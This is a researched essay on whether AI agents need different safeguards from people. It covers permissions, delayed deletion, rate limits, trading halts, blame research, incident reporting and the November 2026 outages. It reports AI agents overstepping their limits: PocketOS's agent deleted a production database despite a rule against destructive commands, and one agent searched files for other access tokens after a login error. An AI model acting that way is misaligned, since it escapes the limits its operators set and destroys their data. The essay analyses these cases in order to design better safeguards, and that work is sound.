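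PocketOS's agent also had a written rule to "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). The rule mentioned only git, a tool for managing versions of code, but the agent deleted the database through the cloud provider's interface. Most engineers would have understood that the rule was meant to protect the database too, and the agent later cited it as a rule it had broken.

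Supporters of the ordinary-failure view can reply that instructions to employees are also requests, and companies rely on them every day. Instructions are still useful if they make destructive commands rarer. But a company shouldn't count them as a second safeguard, because they work only through the agent's judgement, which has already failed by the time it issues such a command. Alexey Grigorev seems to have reached a similar conclusion after losing the DataTalks.Club database. He added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion. According to Chandler, none of his preventive measures involved changing the agent.

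### Permissions, delayed deletion and rate limits

The server that receives a command enforces permission limits by rejecting any action the sender's credential doesn't allow. If Yue's agent had only had permission to read her mail, it could still have suggested deletions, but the server would not have carried them out.

This protection fails if the agent inherits an employee's full access, as in the Kiro outage. It can also fail if the agent finds another credential. In one example from Anthropic's own incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other access tokens. PocketOS's agent did much the same. Administrators have long told staff not to leave passwords unsecured, but ignoring this advice is more dangerous when an agent searches every file.

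Delayed deletion, which keeps deleted data recoverable for a set time, works only if it covers every route into the system. Railway had covered the routes people were most likely to use, but not the one PocketOS's agent used.

A similar delay may have made Yue's case less serious. At least one of the agent's commands moved messages to the trash, and email services often keep those for several weeks. But delayed deletion helps only if someone notices the problem before the waiting period ends, and it doesn't help with actions such as sending an email.

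A rate limit restricts how many actions an operator can complete in a given time. In a common design, the operator starts with an allowance of *b* actions, which refills at *r* actions a minute up to the same maximum. The most it can do in *t* minutes is:

maximum actions = *b* + *rt*

If a rate limit allowed an agent 20 deletions at the start and five more each minute, the agent could delete at most 35 emails in three minutes (20 + 5 × 3). Deleting 1,000 would take more than three hours. A person sorting mail by hand would rarely reach the limit, because people are already limited by how fast they can read and type, and automation removes that constraint.

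Like a staged rollout, a rate limit gives people time to notice a problem that builds up gradually. It wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which the agent deleted with a single command. If one command can delete every message older than a week, the limit needs to apply to the number of messages deleted rather than the number of commands.

### Pre-trade limits and trading halts

Financial markets have used automatic barriers like these for years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule mainly requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes.

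A broker's software can enforce a limit on a customer's exposure by adding each new order to the existing exposure before sending it to an exchange. If the limit is $10 million and the customer already has $9.5 million at risk, the software rejects an order for another $1 million. The check works the same way whether a trader or an algorithm placed the order, and it is fast enough for both.

At Citigroup, automatic blocks of this kind stopped over half of the mistaken basket, while the trader clicked past the warnings. But a rule works only if companies implement it. Knight Capital's failure happened after the market access rule took effect, and the SEC found that Knight's controls didn't meet the rule's requirements.

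A broker's limits can't stop a fall caused by orders from many brokers at once, so exchanges can also halt trading. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index before 3:25 pm pauses the whole stock market for 15 minutes, as does a 13% fall. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

The evidence on whether trading halts reduce losses is mixed. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading in a major S&P 500 futures contract paused for five seconds, just before the price stabilised and began to recover. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider a trade, so the pause may have worked mainly by giving automated orders time to rebalance.

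Market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020. On three of them, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, but nobody can know how those days would have gone without them. The pandemic gave investors a real reason to sell, which a pause couldn't remove. Halts are more likely to help when the selling comes from a malfunction that someone can fix.

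The main objection is that the prospect of a halt can make people sell sooner. As prices approach the threshold, traders who fear being unable to sell may rush to do so, which pushes prices towards it faster. Economists call this the "magnet effect", and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theoretical version of it in 1994.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this theory. Its new rules paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within minutes, and regulators suspended the rules that day. The market was already weak, so the rules may not have caused the whole fall, but setting the two thresholds so close together probably encouraged people to rush to sell.

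Claude Code has a similar halt for a single agent. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent must ask for manual approval again. This limits how long it can keep trying variations of a dangerous action, although the person who then approves its actions may be as tired as the testers were.

### Inherited authority and lost speed

The safeguards differ in how much they rely on a person, how an automated system can get past them, and how much they slow the work.

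| Safeguard | Needs a person's attention? | How it can fail with an automated system | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Yes | Too many requests for the reviewer to read properly | High, and rises with the number of actions |
| Watching and interrupting | Yes | The harm is complete before anyone reacts | Low until someone interrupts |
| Automatic check of each action | No | The check misjudges what the user authorised | Low |
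| Limited permissions | No | The system inherits or finds broader access | None for permitted work, but other tasks have to wait |
| Delayed deletion | Only to notice in time | The system uses a route without the delay | Almost none |
| Rate limit | No | One command affects many records | High for fast systems, little for people |
| Pre-trade limit | No | The broker sets it too high or leaves an account out | Very low |
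| Trading halt | Partly | Traders sell early to avoid it | High, because everyone has to stop |

Most safeguards that don't need a person's attention still work with agents, as the ordinary-failure view claims. For example, a server that blocks data deletion will block it whether the request comes from an engineer or an agent. The view is weaker on approval and monitoring, which lose much of their value when one person has to supervise a fast system for a long time.

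Both kinds of safeguard can weaken when an agent inherits a person's authority. The Kiro agent reportedly had an engineer's broad permissions and exemption from two-person sign-off.

Companies have a commercial reason to remove the slower safeguards. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) argues that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when agents run for hours or several work at once. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though more productive teams may be more likely to adopt it. Isolating an agent from the rest of a company's systems is safer, but someone has to reconfigure the isolation whenever the agent needs a new tool.

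One compromise is to ask for approval less often. Breeanna Whitehead, an AI consultant, told Goldman that users should decide in advance which tasks to delegate fully, which to review quickly and which to keep for people. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of an agent's 1,000 actions needs nearly three hours. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. If that share applied here, eight of the 1,000 actions would be irreversible, and the reviewer could spend five minutes on each of them and finish in 40 minutes.

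This works only if a person or system recognises irreversible actions beforehand. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the classifications behind the 0.8% estimate, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying records by hand. PocketOS's agent misjudged its own command, guessing that the deletion would affect only the test system.

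## Whether the difference lies in perception and reporting

A failure counts as evidence only after someone has decided that it happened, assigned blame and reported it. Automation will look riskier than it is if people judge a machine's error more harshly than the same error by a person, and safer than it is if they mostly blame the person supervising the machine.

### Confidence after an error

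In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments with more than 2,000 people in total. In three, participants predicted how well MBA applicants would do as students. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks. Some participants first saw how the model's predictions turned out, some saw how a person's did, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next predictions or a person's.

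People's errors were about 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the MBA task, and almost twice as large in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes. They also thought people were better at learning from mistakes, which may be why participants forgave human mistakes more easily.

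But people don't always distrust algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst's team also found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. That suggests people object partly to the model's autonomy, but none of these experiments tested the effect of speed.

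Losing confidence in a program quickly after an error can also be reasonable, because the error may come from a defect that every copy shares and that will cause the same failure again. A person's slip is much weaker evidence about the next day's work. But Dietvorst's participants could see how large the model's errors were, and many still made the choice likely to earn them less.

### Blame for a crash

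Experiments on car crashes seem to contradict one another. In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Peng Liu, Yong Du and Zhigang Xu gave 1,267 people descriptions of crashes in which either a person or a self-driving system was driving. Participants tended to rate the same crash as more severe when the system was driving, whether the crash injured or killed someone and whether or not the self-driving car had caused it. The researchers attribute this to feelings, since participants who already felt uneasy about self-driving cars reacted more strongly to the crash.

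Liu and Du then studied cars in which a person and an automated system share control. In four experiments with 1,045 people, participants read about a crash that either the person or the system had caused. They judged the system's crash more harshly, assigned more blame to the system and its makers, and thought the victim deserved more compensation.

Edmond Awad and colleagues, by contrast, found in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) that people blamed a machine less when the human driver sharing control had also made an error. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car and another could override it, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine.

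The researchers asked different questions. People can find a crash more upsetting because a machine was driving, yet not think the machine deserves most of the blame. Liu and Du also compared machine errors with human errors in separate crashes, whereas Awad's team included cases in which both failed in the same crash. There, participants could blame the person for failing to prevent the machine's error, or for overriding a machine that was right. César Hidalgo and colleagues also write in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) that people tend to judge other people by their intentions and machines by their results.

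If these findings carry over to AI agents, autonomy affects blame as well as risk. An engineer who approves an agent's bad command has also made an error, so observers will probably blame the engineer more and the agent less. If the agent runs the command alone and causes the same loss, they may judge it more harshly than they would have judged an engineer who did the same thing.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone". The term partly fits a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while the safety operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators blamed the operator's inattention but also criticised Uber for weak safety practices,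 including poor oversight of its operators. People monitor reliable automation badly, so Uber should have expected some inattention.

There is less direct evidence on AI agents. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, studied the people who delegate rather than those who judge them. Participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they delegated the report by telling a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy. Cheating is not an operational failure, but people who feel less responsible for what an agent does may also check its work less carefully.

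### "Human error" as a label

In these experiments, researchers tell participants who made the error, but after a real accident someone has to decide who made it. *Behind Human Error* (David Woods, Sidney Dekker and three colleagues, 2010) argues that "human error" is a label people attach after the event, once they know how it ended. An investigator can work backwards from the damage to the last person who could have prevented it, and stop there. But that person didn't know what was about to happen, and their decision often made sense given what they could see.

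A technician who pushes on with a difficult installation may look persistent if it works and reckless if it fails. The label also affects the remedy, because a company that blames a careless technician may not ask why one technician could do so much damage. The label "AI error" can similarly divert attention from the people who chose an agent's permissions.

Some errors can be identified without hindsight, so this criticism doesn't make error rates impossible to measure. The Citigroup trader's typing error would have been a slip even if the software had blocked every order. Mistakes are harder to classify, because a bad plan may have looked reasonable at the time. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by counting outcomes, such as deleted databases, and recording the causes separately.

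### Crashes that companies must report

Even a fair count of outcomes depends on who has to report them. Since 2021, the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Since an amendment in 2025, companies have had five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. They must also report less serious crashes of driverless cars each month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

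Ordinary drivers don't report to NHTSA, and many never call the police. NHTSA estimates that police receive no report of about 60% of crashes that only damage property. Suppose driverless cars and human drivers each have 100 minor crashes over the same distance. If the company reports all of its crashes and the drivers report 40 of theirs, the driverless cars will look two and a half times as dangerous. This is why the IIHS researchers had to discard most of the federal records before they could compare Waymo with human drivers.

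The rules also make it harder to compare years. Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report driverless crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, so a later fall in reports might reflect the new threshold instead of better driving. For driver-assistance systems, the count also depends on how manufacturers learn of crashes. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will know about more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

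Companies that run AI agents usually don't have to report outages their agents cause. Finance in the European Union is a partial exception. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms have had to report major computer incidents since January 2025, whether a person or a program caused them. Because the rule covers both, it doesn't make either look worse than the other.

### How incident databases select cases

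When failures don't have to be reported, researchers mostly rely on the news. A failure enters a collection such as the AI Incident Database only if someone notices it and makes it public, a contributor submits the story, and an editor agrees that AI was involved. A novel failure is more likely to get through nearly every one of these stages. Suppose AI agents and human engineers each delete 1,000 production databases a year. If 2% of the agents' deletions become news but only 0.1% of the engineers' do, readers will hear about 20 deletions by agents and one by an engineer.

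The PocketOS deletion at Railway drew far more attention than a similar deletion there that a customer may have made by hand. An AI incident database would leave out a deletion made by hand, so it cannot show whether agents fail more often than people.

Selection can also cause agent failures to be underreported. A company that sells AI tools has a reason to keep an agent's failure quiet, and a company that restores its data within an hour may never mention the loss. Nobody knows whether this outweighs any overreporting. These databases are therefore poor evidence of how often a kind of failure happens, though they are good evidence that it can happen.

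### Surveys of "rogue agents" and AI-caused outages

Surveys seem to provide the missing rates. In September 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the rogue agents had affected the firms or their customers. In October, *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covered a survey by Undo, which sells debugging software. Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August, and 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

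That figure counts organisations, not failures per change. If such incidents occur independently and at the same average rate in every company, the chance that a company has none in six months is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of incidents. For 19% of companies to have none:

e^(−*m*) = 0.19

*m* = −ln 0.19 ≈ 1.66

If each company made 1,000 changes with AI in that time, about one change in 600 caused an incident. If each made 100,000, about one in 60,000 did. Either rate would leave about 81% of companies with at least one incident, and a company that uses AI more is more likely to have had one even if its tools are safer.

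The survey also doesn't compare AI with work done by hand. Almost every large company has probably had an incident linked to code that people wrote, and a survey could report that as an alarming figure too. "Linked to" can mean that AI wrote the faulty line or only that someone used AI on the same project. "Rogue" is even vaguer, because some managers will apply it to an AI that deletes a database and others to a chatbot that gives an odd reply.

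Undo benefits if readers worry about debugging, but its survey still helps show what engineering leaders are concerned about. According to Stokel-Walker, 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it. If that is roughly right, some companies are giving up a safeguard to gain speed. But the figure needs a comparison, because engineers also maintain old code they don't fully understand.

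### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 shows how hard it is to assign a cause even when the public pays close attention. Within six days, major failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Many people suspected AI, but they meant different things. An AI system might have taken the action that caused an outage, as at PocketOS, or AI might have sped up or put pressure on work that people then did badly. It is also possible that AI had no role.

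Senator Mark Warner's explanation is that organisations are hurrying to patch flaws found by AI, which means that AI put pressure on human work, and that pressure is real. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites the security firm Qualys, which found that Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model.

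Twenty times as many patches would cause about 20 times as many failures, even if each patch were as safe as before. Hurried testing would also make each patch riskier. But the general trend doesn't establish the cause of any particular outage.

| Organisation | Its explanation | Other claims and findings | AI's role on present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A dormant defect from July | Its final report ruled out an attack and AI tools | None shown |
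| FAA, 13 November | A bad router installation | The companies involved blame one another | None shown |
| JPMorgan, 16 November | A software bug | Unnamed sources describe an update that the bank withdrew, and officials link the outage to patching | It may have hurried human work |
| NSA, reported 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | Unnamed sources and Warner's office blame patching | It may have hurried human work |

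Microsoft said early on that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI", IBTimes Australia reports. The July change took several weeks to roll out, so it doesn't look like a rushed patch. Warner's explanation could still apply to a smaller part of the failure. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told CBS that the old software had interacted with "a new update" and a shift in traffic, according to Radar Online's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026). He may have meant the new version that engineers were installing at the time. The installation had taken some servers out of service. But Microsoft says the maintenance, traffic shift and peak demand combined were within normal limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

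The FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. Bryan Bedford, the head of the agency, gives the FAA's preliminary findings in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, not knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault, and "forced it through", which set off a flood of messages that spread across the network.

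The work was part of a move from copper wire to fibre, not a response to flaws that AI had found. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also said the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, played no role. The patching explanation therefore fits this outage poorly.

The dispute over the technician closely matches Woods and Dekker's criticism. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* notes that 68 similar devices had been installed elsewhere without trouble, and that an unnecessary setting on this one was on by default. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that Cisco, which made one type, blamed L3Harris for using the setting in the wrong part of the network. The maker of the other type said its device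 had worked the way L3Harris configured it.

Duffy blamed L3Harris and asked for an investigation. He also requested an audit of the FAA's oversight of the contractor, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Each party had money at stake, including the FAA, which wanted Congress to approve $50 billion for modernisation. The technician's decision probably started the flood, but it could stop flights across the country only because a fault at one minor site could spread through the network.

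JPMorgan blamed a software bug for its outage. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the bank had to withdraw an update to its mainframe software and that neither an attack nor malicious AI was involved, according to eju.tv's *Los bancos se apresuran a blindarse* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the disruption to a sore arm after a vaccination, implying that a security patch had caused it. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed rapid patching for recent banking glitches, according to Betz's *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (2026). But JPMorgan has not publicly confirmed that the faulty update was a security patch. The main bank regulator called the outage an "isolated incident" and planned its own investigation, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026).

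The NSA said its classified network had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Anne Neuberger, a former senior official there, told the Financial Times that she suspected the agency had applied several patches at once. Singh reports both statements in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. They are compatible, because an agency can install urgent patches during maintenance it had already scheduled.

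The strongest evidence that patching caused the outages at JPMorgan and the NSA is a Washington Sun report. The report, quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026), cites three sources who said Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix AI-found flaws caused the outages. A spokesperson for Warner also told Fortune that botched patches were linked to the NSA and banking outages. Both accounts are second-hand, but they apparently originate with the organisations themselves, which would know the cause. The organisations also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since rushing to protect customers sounds better than poor testing.

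Some coverage changed this claim. In the full headline of *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), AI "caused" the outages, but the article describes updates that people installed to protect against AI-assisted attacks. Nothing published about these four outages supports the idea that an AI system shut down the banks, though a reader who saw only the headline could reasonably conclude that.

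### Unrelated outages under the same pressure

Officials repeatedly said the outages were unrelated. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated a connection. *Major banks go down in America's everything-is-broken era* (Rahmanan, 2026) reports that authorities had found no common cause and that the FAA had ruled out a link with Microsoft's failure.

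This doesn't contradict Warner. Pressure to patch could make separate outages more likely even though each has its own immediate cause, just as heavy rain can cause separate crashes across a city. On present evidence, this pressure may have contributed at JPMorgan and the NSA, but probably not at the FAA and at most slightly at Microsoft.

Some people thought the timing was too unlikely to be chance. T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". Whether he is right depends on how common such outages are. If 30 outages of this prominence happen each year, independently and at random, the chance of four or more in a given six-day period is about 0.17%. But a year contains about 61 such periods, so the chance that at least one of them has four or more is about 10%. If only five such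 outages happen each year, that chance falls to about one in 10,000. Nobody has published an agreed count, so the timing alone proves little about whether the outages were a coincidence.

News coverage can also make a cluster look larger. On the day of JPMorgan's failure, customers reported problems at several other banks. Daitzman notes in *A Week of Failures Exposes America's Digital Fragility* that Bank of America said its systems were working normally and U.S. Bank said it was not directly affected. JPMorgan explained that its fault could delay payments involving other banks. Someone counting customer complaints could therefore have counted one failure several times.

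No independent body has examined the outages together, and the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves. According to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created to study serious cyber incidents, has had no members since January 2025.

First impressions of a failure's cause can also be wrong. When another FAA failure grounded flights in 2023, many people feared a cyberattack, but the agency later found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

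### How reporting changes the risk

Even if people judge machines too harshly, the machines may still be more dangerous. Suppose observers rate every automated failure as twice as bad as it is. A system that does three times as much harm as the person it replaced will seem six times as harmful to them, when it is in fact three times as harmful. The experiments on trust and blame measure this bias, so they can't show how much harm machines or people do.

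Reporting can also affect how much harm occurs. For example, Railway closed the gap in its deletion safeguards after PocketOS's founder publicised what his agent had done. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential accounts of safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. To encourage reporting, the FAA generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations if they report them within ten days. These reports help the industry fix some hazards before they cause an accident.

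Fear of blame can lead companies to underreport failures. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by General Motors' Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. After the full facts emerged, California suspended the company's driverless permit, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.

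If Cruise's omission had gone unnoticed, other cars might have kept the same fault for longer. A company has more reason to hide a machine's error if it expects a harsher reaction to it than to a person's. Public bias against machines could therefore cause their failures to be underreported and make the known ones look worse.
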